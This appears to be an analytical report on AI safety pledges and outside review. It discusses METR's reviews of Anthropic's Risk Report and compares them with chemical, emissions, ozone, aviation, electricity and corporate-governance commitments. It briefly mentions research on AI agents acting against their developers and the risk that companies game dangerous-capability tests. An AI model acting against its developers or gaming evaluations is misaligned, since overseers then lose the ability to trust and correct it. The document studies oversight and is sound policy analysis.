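METR reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20. They called it relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked it, but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed some wording and a point of method but none of its conclusions.

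The review of the automated-research section came out on November 5, together with a much larger investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR agreed with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the public report had understated the speedup.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative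 than "less than two".

The public statement was literally true if the factor was 1.97. But a factor of two is also the figure in Anthropic's threshold, and readers of the public version would probably have assumed a comfortable margin, while Anthropic knew there was hardly any. Anthropic could have added the estimate and its uncertainty in one sentence, and it is hard to see how that could have helped a competitor.

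METR's larger investigation ran from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of its training, forecasts and interviews with staff. METR received more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That figure could range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and most of these assumptions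 fit the data about equally well. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, an estimate it called subjective.

Outsiders couldn't have made the same calculation, because part of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that results from the public models alone could fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. That reading became hard to defend once METR added the internal models. Delayed reporting can therefore hide a change in the rate of progress as well as individual events.

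### The redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

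This was a change from earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) about the risk of AI agents acting against their developers inside the companies. The published report included everything important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The most likely explanation for the change is the difference in subject, since evidence about how a company speeds up its research is valuable to rivals, while evidence about an agent's misbehavior is embarrassing.

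Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up.

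There is a real safety argument for the redactions. If the danger is that AI development is moving too quickly, publishing a guide to moving faster would make it worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular case. The safety argument is strongest for training methods and weakest for overall results. Anthropic also withheld METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. Policymakers would want to know about these, but so would competitors deciding what to invest in.

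A company can keep information from competitors and still share it with officials. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A confidential submission to a regulator with technical staff would serve the same purpose with less confrontation.

METR's review also took time, appearing 83 days after the Risk Report and 113 days after the coverage date. Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days when a review is compulsory. A reviewer could hardly have investigated in this depth that quickly, so the company may have to choose between a fast check of its reasoning and a slow check of its evidence. One solution would be to have reviewers work inside the company continuously, so they already know the evidence when a report is due.

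The policy will automatically require an outside review for the first time if the next Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic concludes is past the research threshold and the redactions are as extensive as in November.

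## Environmental pledges: what measured results show

Unlike researchers who grade AI pledges, those who study pollution pledges don't have to rely on voluntary disclosure. Since 1987, large US factories have had to report how much of each of several hundred toxic chemicals they release. This requirement applies whether or not a factory's owner has made a pledge, so researchers can compare companies that made one with companies that didn't. The companies estimate the figures themselves, and some change their methods from year to year, but the figures are still much better than a pledge's progress reports.

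### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt. The codes covered more than 100 management practices but didn't specify any level of emissions. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the program's first decade.

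King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the level expected for a facility of the same size and line of business. Companies with higher emissions relative to the expected level were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program.

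Every study of a voluntary pledge faces a selection problem, because companies choose whether to join. A company with dirty plants might join to get help or to deflect criticism. It might then improve quickly because it hasn't yet made the cheap changes, or slowly because its equipment is old. Another company might join to get credit for a cleanup it was about to do anyway. A simple comparison of members with non-members can't separate these differences from the effect of the pledge.

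King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members, even after allowing for size, initial emissions and several other differences. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they also allowed for fixed differences between companies, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care didn't help than that it did harm.

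Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, handled selection differently. They used conditions at a company's other plants, which could push the company to join without directly changing emissions at the plant they were studying. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, for example, might make Dow more likely to join but shouldn't directly affect emissions at its plant in Louisiana. This works only if the two plants don't share cleaner technology.

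Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equals nearly four years of progress. The size of the effect seems to depend on the method. Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average change in pollution per employee, and an increase of 7 to 9% in only a few versions of the analysis. Neither paper found that members reduced their pollution on average.

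A pledge could increase pollution by relieving the pressure on companies that sign it. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen." Outsiders can't easily tell careful companies from careless ones when both belong to the same program. King and Lenox also found that nonmembers began improving faster after 1990 while members kept improving at their old rate, perhaps because critics had shifted their focus to nonmembers. An AI developer with a weak safety framework might benefit in the same way from appearing on a list of companies that have safety frameworks.

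The results for accidents are more encouraging. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members also showed a reduction, but a smaller one of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants each year. Perhaps the program did better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while the harm from routine emissions falls mostly on other people. Companies therefore already want to prevent accidents, and shared advice may be enough to help them do it.

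### What outside certification added

The lack of outside checks was the obvious likely cause, and from 2005 the association required members to be certified by independent auditors. Two studies compared members with non-members before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

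These studies isolate the effect of certification better than most research isolates the effect of any single feature of a pledge, because the rest of the program changed less. But they tested only one kind of certification, in which auditors checked whether a company had a management system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, not whether its emissions were below any limit. The annual outside review of Anthropic's procedures is similar, so the chemical studies give some reason to expect little from it on its own.

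The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still publishes results without a comparison group, so they don't show what members would have emitted without Responsible Care. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. The 2024 edition reported a 2% increase since 2017, along with a 14% rise in the number of facilities reporting.

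None of these studies could test the effect of penalties, because Responsible Care had hardly any. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the US nuclear industry's safety institute, which could pass its findings to a government regulator. The institute did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear program is widely considered a success, but it had fewer companies and less competition, so the comparison can't show how much the regulator contributed. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King concludes that effective programs combine outside pressure with impartial checks.

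### How much of the fall did 33/50 cause?

In February 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched 33/50, its first voluntary program. It aimed to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies set their own goals and faced no penalty for missing them or dropping out. The agency rewarded participants with certificates and publicity. Nearly 1,300 companies joined, and the country reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early. In its final record of the program, the EPA (1999) credited this primarily to the participants.

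As a rough test of that claim, the table converts the agency's own totals into average yearly reductions before and during the program. "Releases" here includes waste that factories sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal.

| Releases | Yearly fall, 1988–1990 | Yearly fall, 1990–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| The 17 targeted chemicals | 8.0% | 11.9% |
| Other reported chemicals | 7.4% | 5.7% |
| Targeted chemicals, participants | 10.8% | 14.6% |
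| Targeted chemicals, non-participants | 3.6% | 8.5% |

The first two rows look good for the program, since the targeted chemicals began to fall faster while the decline in the others slowed. The last two rows are less favorable. Participants were already cutting the 17 targeted chemicals much faster than non-participants before the program existed, and after 1990 both groups sped up, non-participants by slightly more.

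Legal requirements are a likely cause of the decline in releases. The EPA deliberately chose chemicals that it was due to regulate under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, and companies that made early cuts could get extra time to meet the new standards. The United States was also phasing out two of the 17 chemicals under the Montreal Protocol because they damage the ozone layer. Releases of one of these two, an industrial solvent, fell by 88% between 1988 and 1995, although releases of the 15 chemicals outside the treaty still fell by 50%. The program might also have influenced companies that were invited but never signed up.

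How much credit the pledge deserves depends on what participants would have done without it:

- Of the total fall between 1988 and 1995, 28% came before the program and another 23% came later from non-participants. If the pledge caused everything that participants did after 1990, it accounts for the remaining 49%.
- If participants would otherwise have matched the non-participants' rate, the pledge accounts for about 17%.
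- If they would have kept the lead they already had, it accounts for none.

Congress's auditors reached a similar view while the program was still running. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994) concluded that most of the reductions up to 1992 could not readily be attributed to the program. Releases of the targeted chemicals had fallen by 40% since 1988, but releases of the other chemicals had also fallen, by 34%.

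The companies' individual pledges had a further weakness, because the 1988 baseline let them count cuts they had already made. Companies with measurable goals promised to cut 370 million pounds and cut 507 million. But they had cut 164 million pounds, or 44% of what they promised, by 1990, before the EPA sent the first invitation. Corporate climate targets can have the same flaw if the company chooses the baseline year. Another 186 companies missed their goals, and their combined releases rose slightly during the program.

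More careful studies disagree about the effect. *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) corrected for selection among chemical companies and found that joining significantly reduced releases between 1991 and 1993. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) examined 2,034 facilities whose 197 parent companies had all joined, and found that facilities that had also made their own commitments did no better than the rest. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) also looked at individual facilities but found that those that joined cut their releases significantly faster than those that didn't.

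The choice of comparison group probably explains part of the disagreement. Vidovic and Khanna compared facilities within participating companies, so they tested what a facility's own commitment added to its parent's. If the parent's pledge had improved all its facilities equally, their method would not have detected the improvement. Bi and Khanna also included facilities whose parents never joined. In an earlier draft, *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (2008), they counted 1,033 of the participating companies' 5,832 facilities as participants. A study that treats all 5,832 as participants could easily miss an effect at the 1,033 that took part.

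The pledge may well have sped up reductions at some facilities, but it probably caused well under half of the national fall. These studies roughly isolate the effect of joining, but they can't isolate the effect of threatened regulation, because a coming law affects companies whether or not they join.

### The carmakers' promise and the threat of law

A European pledge on car emissions shows that threat more clearly, because the threat was distant for about eight years and then suddenly close. In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer by 2008. That was roughly a quarter below the 1995 average of about 186 grams. Japanese and Korean carmakers made the same promise for 2009.

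The European promise depended on suitable low-sulfur fuels being available, foreign competitors making equivalent commitments, and governments not holding back fuel-efficient technologies such as diesel engines. The condition on foreign commitments amounted to a competitor clause, but the parties satisfied it at the start by getting the competitors to sign.

Monitoring was fairly good. The association and the Commission reported jointly on progress toward an interim range of 165 to 170 grams in 2003, and EU governments had to collect official data on the cars sold in their countries. Everyone could therefore see years before the deadline that the promise was failing. But the target applied to the association as a whole, so no single company was responsible for a shortfall. The Commission's only sanction was a warning that it would propose a law if the promise failed.

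Carmakers had pledged to cut the average emissions of new cars in the EU to 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008. The average fell by a little over two grams a year from 1995, reaching about 161 grams in 2006. In February 2007, the European Commission announced that it would legislate. By 2008, the average was about 154 grams, and the industry had made roughly 70% of the promised cut. The average reached 140 grams in 2010, two years late, after falling by about six grams a year since 2007, nearly three times the earlier rate.

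The EU adopted the law in April 2009. It set a fleet average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and gave each manufacturer a target based on the weight of its cars. The fine increased with how far a manufacturer exceeded its target and how many cars it sold. Under the initial rates, a company that sold a million cars and exceeded its target by five grams would owe €235 million, far more than the maximum fine for a violation of California's AI law.

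The improvement began before the EU could fine anyone, which suggests that companies respond to a law once they believe it is coming. New cars take years to design, so a company that expects a binding limit in 2012 has to start early. A threat to legislate in ten years' time if a promise failed apparently had much less effect. But fuel prices peaked in 2008, a recession pushed buyers toward smaller cars, and several governments introduced subsidies or taxes that favored efficient models. The timing is consistent with companies responding to the threat of law, but it can't show how much of the improvement was due to these other causes.

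Manufacturers met the 130-gram limit in 2013, two years early, but only in the official laboratory test. Independent comparisons found that in the early 2000s cars used roughly 10% more fuel on the road than in the test, and by the mid-2010s around 40% more. A good part of the official improvement therefore did not occur on the road. A binding penalty gives companies a strong reason to do well on whatever the regulator measures, and a penalty based on a dangerous-capability test would do the same.

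### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol shows that an agreement can have many ways out of its commitments and still hold. Governments signed it in 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The original treaty required developed countries only to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

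The parties could move this quickly because of the treaty's revision clause. Expert panels review the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years. Based on these reviews, the parties can adjust the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. They try to agree by consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The adjustment binds every party after six months, without national ratification. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

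The parties have nearly always used adjustments to tighten the limits. The treaty's wording doesn't guarantee this, but a government that wants a weaker limit has to persuade most of the others, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can each weaken a threshold alone.

Developed countries had to stop using methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, by 2005, except for "critical" uses. To get an exemption, a government had to show that a particular group of users had no technically and economically feasible alternative and that losing the gas would significantly disrupt their market. It also had to show that it was looking for substitutes. A technical committee reviewed the request, and the treaty's parties then approved an amount for a particular year. The government had to apply again for each further year. It couldn't pay a fixed sum instead of complying, as suppliers can under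 some renewable-energy rules.

The United States received the largest exemptions:

| Year | US critical-use exemption, metric tons | Share of US use in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | about 9,600 | 37% |
| 2008 | about 5,400 | 21% |
| 2011 | about 2,100 | 8% |
| 2014 | about 440 | 1.7% |
| 2016 | about 235 | 0.9% |

The exemption process was lenient at first. The treaty limited each developed country to 30% of its 1991 level in 2003 and 2004, but the American exemption for 2005, when the ban was due to start, allowed more than that. The parties argued about it so much that they had to hold an extraordinary meeting in 2004. The exempted amounts then shrank every year, and the United States stopped requesting exemptions after 2016.

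Methyl bromide has a second exemption, which lets governments use unlimited amounts to fumigate traded goods such as timber and grain for quarantine purposes. Governments decide for themselves which uses qualify. Worldwide use under this exemption stayed at around 10,000 metric tons a year while the critical uses almost disappeared. Because both exemptions cover the same chemical over the same years, comparing them is about as close as the treaty comes to an experiment on self-judged clauses. The comparison is imperfect, since many importing countries insist on methyl bromide and a shipper may have no substitute. Still, the result is what Bagwell and Staiger's model would predict for a free, self-judged exit. OpenAI's competitor clause also has no outside judge, and it has no expiry date.

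Two other features gave countries reasons to join and stay. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, so a country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to meet the limits and, from 1991, money from a common fund to pay for the change.

The parties also distinguished between inability and refusal to comply. When Russia warned in 1995 that it would miss the CFC deadline, they restricted its exports and backed international funding to close its factories. The factories stopped production about five years later.

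Expert panels, majority adjustments, trade limits and the fund all accompanied the treaty's success, but nobody can say how much each contributed. Every country has joined, so there is no comparison group, and the parties adopted most of these features within a few years of each other. Only the comparison between the two methyl bromide exemptions begins to separate the effect of one feature from the rest. The treaty also addressed an easier problem than most, because a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs and several of them could profit from selling the substitutes.

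### Leaving Kyoto and revising Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had stricter penalties on paper than the Montreal Protocol. A developed country that exceeded its limit on greenhouse gases for 2008 to 2012 had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30%, and lost the right to sell emission allowances. But any country could leave on a year's notice.

Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 the government gave notice that it would withdraw, and its environment minister estimated that complying would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect on December 15, 2012, about two weeks before the commitment period ended, so Canada never faced the penalty for missing its target. Withdrawing carried no penalty, so, as with the GATT's escape clauses,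 the strength of the commitment depended on the easiest way out.

The Montreal Protocol has almost the same withdrawal clause as the Kyoto Protocol, yet no country has used it. A country that left Montreal would have faced trade limits, while a country that left Kyoto lost little except some goodwill. This difference supports the idea that a penalty has to still apply after a member leaves. But Canada, which left Kyoto, was also expanding its oil production, its main trading partner had never ratified Kyoto, and replacing fossil fuels costs far more than replacing CFCs. Canada might have left even if it had faced trade limits.

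Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own climate target. Article 4.11 allows it to adjust the target at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition", so it can adopt a tougher one without waiting for the next five-year round. Lawyers disagree about whether the article forbids a weaker target or only discourages one. The difference is small in practice, because the committee that oversees compliance must be "non-punitive" and can't impose fines or trade restrictions.

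Brazil showed in 2020 how a government can get around a rule that it may only tighten its pledge. It kept its promise to cut emissions by 43% from their 2005 level by 2030, but raised its estimate of the 2005 level from about 2.1 billion metric tons to 2.8 billion. The same percentage then allowed about 1.6 billion tons in 2030 instead of 1.2 billion. Brazil could say that it hadn't weakened its target, and better data can be a legitimate reason to revise a baseline. After much criticism, it returned to roughly the original limit in 2023. An AI company with a similar rule for its safety policy could get around it by redefining a threshold.

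Many governments have strengthened their targets since 2015, but there is no way to tell how many would have done so without Article 4.11. The article also does not bind a government that leaves the Paris Agreement. The United States withdrew in November 2020 after giving the required year's notice, rejoined three months later, and withdrew again in January 2026 after another year's notice.

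## Alternative compliance in aviation, electricity and company law

A government that wanted to keep using methyl bromide after 2005 needed permission from the other parties to the Montreal Protocol. Regulators in other fields also let people meet a duty in a different way, and they need safeguards to stop the alternative from becoming an exemption. US aviation rules require approval in advance, several US states charge electricity suppliers a fixed price for not meeting the duty directly, and the UK's governance code asks companies to publish their reason for departing from it.

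### Aviation: approval before use

When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft and expects it in others of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive that sets out how owners must fix the problem. Some owners can't follow it, perhaps because an earlier repair covers the part they must inspect. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directive (AD)*, an owner with no alternative way to comply would have to follow the directive anyway, which may be impossible, or ground the aircraft.

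The rule in the eCFR's *§ 39.19 May I address the unsafe condition* therefore lets anyone propose an "alternative method of compliance" that provides an acceptable level of safety. The FAA's *Alternative Methods of Compliance* (2016) sets out the procedure:

1. The applicant identifies the aircraft and the exact paragraphs of the directive, and describes the alternative in detail.
2. The applicant supplies data showing that the alternative resolves the unsafe condition. This could be an analysis showing that an earlier repair redirects the load, so that the part won't crack. An applicant who wants more time can't simply cite the later deadline in the manufacturer's instructions.
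3. The FAA inspector who knows the operator best can add comments. The manager of the office responsible for the directive then makes the decision.
4. The applicant waits for written approval. A spoken yes doesn't count.
5. The operator notifies its inspector before using the alternative and records the approval in the aircraft's maintenance records.
6. If the FAA later finds that the alternative isn't safe enough, it can revoke the approval. The operator must then follow the original directive or get another alternative approved.

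The FAA applies this strictly. An operator that swaps one specified fastener for another without approval breaks the law every time the aircraft flies. Even installing a later version of the required software or correcting an obvious misprint, such as "lint-free clothes" for "lint-free cloths", needs approval.

The FAA also limits the burden on operators. It approves corrections of misprints for every operator at once, and it can handle urgent requests outside office hours. Since 2011 some manufacturers have marked the critical steps in their instructions, and operators can vary the other steps by accepted methods without asking the FAA. Anthropic dropped its lists of required controls partly because it found them too rigid, whereas the FAA has kept its lists and approves exceptions to them.

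Manufacturers have a similar option when they seek approval for a new design. Under the *Code of Federal Regulations*, a manufacturer submits its design, test reports and calculations. If the design misses an airworthiness requirement, the FAA can approve it only if it finds that other features compensate and provide "an equivalent level of safety". The manufacturer must also certify this, but a federal statute reproduced by OpenJurist adds that the compensating features must be "as agreed upon by the Administrator", the head of the FAA.

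"Equivalent" is stricter than "acceptable" because the aircraft must be as safe as one that meets the requirement. OpenAI's test, that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk, includes no such comparison.

### The 737 MAX: when the manufacturer's staff decide

The FAA can authorize engineers who work for a manufacturer to approve some alternative ways of complying, and Boeing had a unit that carried out certification work on the agency's behalf. The practical case for delegating is that a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft best and the FAA would need many more staff to replace them.

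Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilots' input, contributed to both accidents. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, reported that congressional investigators blamed failures by Boeing's engineers, deception by the company and significant errors in government oversight.

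The inquiries are good evidence about delegation, which the FAA uses both for certifying new designs and for alternatives to safety directives. They aren't evidence against the procedure above, because they concerned only the certification of a new design.

The House investigators documented several cases in which Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA failed to give it information that could have made the aircraft safer, according to Business Jet Traveler. In some, an employee raised a concern inside Boeing in 2016 but didn't tell the FAA, and Boeing didn't adequately change the design.

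Boeing also withheld the result of a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to share the result, and the investigators considered this a strong argument for creating one.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general reached similar conclusions. According to HSToday, the inspector general found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the structure of Boeing's unit didn't ensure that its staff were independent enough. The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. An approval process can therefore fail even when everyone follows it, if the approver doesn't see or understand important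 evidence.

Involving the regulator directly doesn't completely solve this. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times when the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. The tests took place after the crashes, when both organizations were under intense scrutiny.

The staff who judge safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic have a conflict of interest like that of Boeing's authorized employees, though a government agency gave the Boeing employees their authority and could take it away.

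### Electricity: a price for each missing megawatt-hour

Massachusetts requires electricity suppliers to get a rising share of their power from renewable sources. Suppliers prove compliance with certificates, each representing one megawatt-hour of qualifying generation. For the main category of newer sources, the required share in 2026 is 30% of a supplier's sales.

Under the state rules in Justia's *Code of Massachusetts Regulations*, a supplier that doesn't have enough certificates can discharge its obligation "in whole or in part" by making an alternative compliance payment. The Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources' *Notices and Updates* gives the 2026 rate for this category as $40 per missing megawatt-hour.

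Suppose a supplier sells one million megawatt-hours in 2026. It needs 300,000 certificates, leaving aside solar programs that have their own rates. The certificate prices below are invented.

| Certificates available | What the supplier does | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| As many as it needs at $25 | Buys 300,000 | $7.5 million |
| 200,000 at $35, and no more below $40 | Buys 200,000 and pays for the missing 100,000 | $11 million |
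| None below $40 | Pays for all 300,000 | $12 million |

The supplier never has to spend more than $12 million, however scarce renewable power becomes. That is 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour sold, so the cap also limits the added cost to customers if the supplier passes it on.

A supplier can meet its obligation by making the payment instead of buying certificates, and breaks the rules if it does neither. In its summary of a related Massachusetts standard, the Clean Air Task Force (2025) lists such payments as a way of containing costs, separately from the penalties for noncompliance.

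The same cap limits how much renewable power the rule can bring about. Suppose a new wind farm would be worth building only if it could sell its certificates for $55. If the payment were $70, suppliers that couldn't find cheaper certificates would buy from the wind farm. If it were $40, they would make the payment instead, so nobody would build the wind farm. If every additional source of renewable power cost more than $40, the obligation would in effect be a $40 fee. The price would then be below the lower limit in the theory of priced exits.

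The fee would still do some good, since it goes to a state clean energy center. But the center might take years to turn the money into new generating capacity, if it ever did.

Massachusetts's alternative compliance payment started at $50 in 2003 and rose with inflation to $71.57 in 2020. The state then cut it in steps to $40 by 2023 and stopped adjusting it for inflation. Under the old formula it would have been about $89 in 2026. Whether $40 is too low depends on how it compares with the cost of new renewable power. For one of its solar programs, the state still charges $232, almost six times as much.

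Suppliers can't set the rate themselves or lower it in an expensive year. The department told the Massachusetts Legislature that it held four public hearings in 2019 and received more than 2,500 written comments on its proposed changes. The state could still set the rate badly despite this process.

### Company law: comply or explain

The UK Corporate Governance Code recommends that the chair of a listed company be independent when appointed and serve for no more than nine years. A company can depart from a provision if it explains why. Shareholders judge the explanation and can vote against the directors if they find it inadequate.

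*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) covers 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the UK's corporate governance code rose, but companies that departed from it often gave standard explanations.

The figures come from *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005), an earlier version of the study. The researchers checked eight provisions for each company in each year. Companies complied in roughly 90% of the checks. They gave no reason for not complying in about 2%, a general reason in 6%, and a specific reason in only 2%.

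An explanation counted as specific if it gave circumstances that someone could verify. The researchers didn't judge whether it made business sense, so even two in ten may be too high. For example, neither BBA nor Reuters had a senior independent director, someone other than the chair to whom people could take their concerns. BBA explained that it had recently appointed three new non-executive directors and wanted the board to settle before choosing one. Reuters said only that it considered the appointment unnecessary at present.

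Most companies repeated the same explanation every year until they complied, which suggests that shareholders rarely challenged them. The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions, and for years had no non-executive directors or audit committee. Its shareholders apparently didn't object while business was good. They demanded changes after the company took over a rival in 2004 and issued a series of profit warnings. Morrison appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005.

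Share returns also suggest that investors weren't reading closely. After adjusting for company size and valuation, Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that shares in companies that complied or gave specific reasons returned over 12 percentage points a year more than shares in companies that gave general reasons or none. If many investors had noticed this, their trading should have narrowed the gap. The calculation didn't adjust for rising shares' tendency to keep rising for a while, so the true gap may be smaller.

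Faure-Grimaud and colleagues suggested making a provision compulsory if companies that departed from it gave no reason more often than they gave a specific one. The same test would be useful for AI safeguards. It is hard to think of a good reason for a developer to drop multi-factor authentication, so that could be compulsory. There are many good reasons to change a biology test, so developers could be free to do that if they explained why.

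The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which publishes the code, still finds many explanations inadequate. The latest official review, summarized in the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), found that 39 of 100 sampled companies departed from at least one provision, up from 25 a year earlier. Some of the 39 clearly explained their reasons, the risks and what they had done about them, but the quality of explanations was inconsistent. Companies also too often reported what their boards had discussed or decided without explaining what changed as a result.

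The rise from 25 to 39 doesn't show that governance got worse. The 2026 review was the first under a new version of the code. The number had already fallen sharply from 73 in 2022, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025). The FRC doesn't treat departures from the code as failures, and in March it published guidance to persuade investors to take the same view. This suggests that some investors still look for compliance and pay little attention to companies' reasons for departing.

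The 2025 review gives an example of a weak explanation. The code recommends that an outsider help review the board's performance at least every three years. One company said it had used an anonymous internal questionnaire, which it considered sufficient. The FRC would also have liked to know when the last external review took place, why the company had skipped this one, whether it planned another and what the questionnaire had found. An AI company that replaces a safeguard could answer much the same questions about the old measure and the new one.

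### Which safeguards AI pledges use

AI pledges mostly rely on published reasons, as in OpenAI's competitor clause, Anthropic's reports on changed safeguards and California's rule on revised frameworks.

Companies have kept giving weak explanations under the UK code for decades, even though the shareholders who read them have money at stake and can vote on who runs the company. Most people whom a dangerous model could harm have no such vote, and the investors who do may welcome an early release.

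Frontier AI laws and pledges rarely require an outsider to approve an alternative means of compliance before a company uses it. California requires such approval only for following federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's. The EU AI Act's alternative route comes close, but the relevant article doesn't require providers to wait for the Commission's answer. In the companies' own frameworks, the people who approve a change in safeguards belong to the company or its governing bodies.

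No major AI pledge lets a company pay a set price instead of keeping a safeguard, and paying California's penalty doesn't make a developer compliant. This is probably for the best. Massachusetts can charge for each missing megawatt-hour of renewable power because one matters about as much as another, and extra renewable power later can make up for much of the shortfall. Missing safeguards can't be counted this way, and no later payment could reverse a catastrophe.

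The potential harm from a dangerous model is much closer to that of a plane crash than to that of a badly composed board, which favors requiring prior approval for any reduction in an important safeguard. The approver would need enough technical staff to understand the evidence, and the developer would need a duty to hand over unfavorable results, a duty Boeing didn't have. A company that found a flaw in a safeguard might have to wait for approval before replacing it. Regulators could reduce the delay by marking the critical steps, as aviation regulators do, so that a developer could improve a test or strengthen a filter without approval.

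## Insurance and finance: promises tied to money

Prior approval needs a regulator with enough technical staff. A contract can impose a financial penalty for breaking a safety promise without such a regulator, because an insurer can refuse a claim and a lender can charge more interest. English insurance law penalized broken promises this way for more than two centuries, so harshly that judges kept looking for ways to avoid imposing the penalty.

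### A rule too strict to keep

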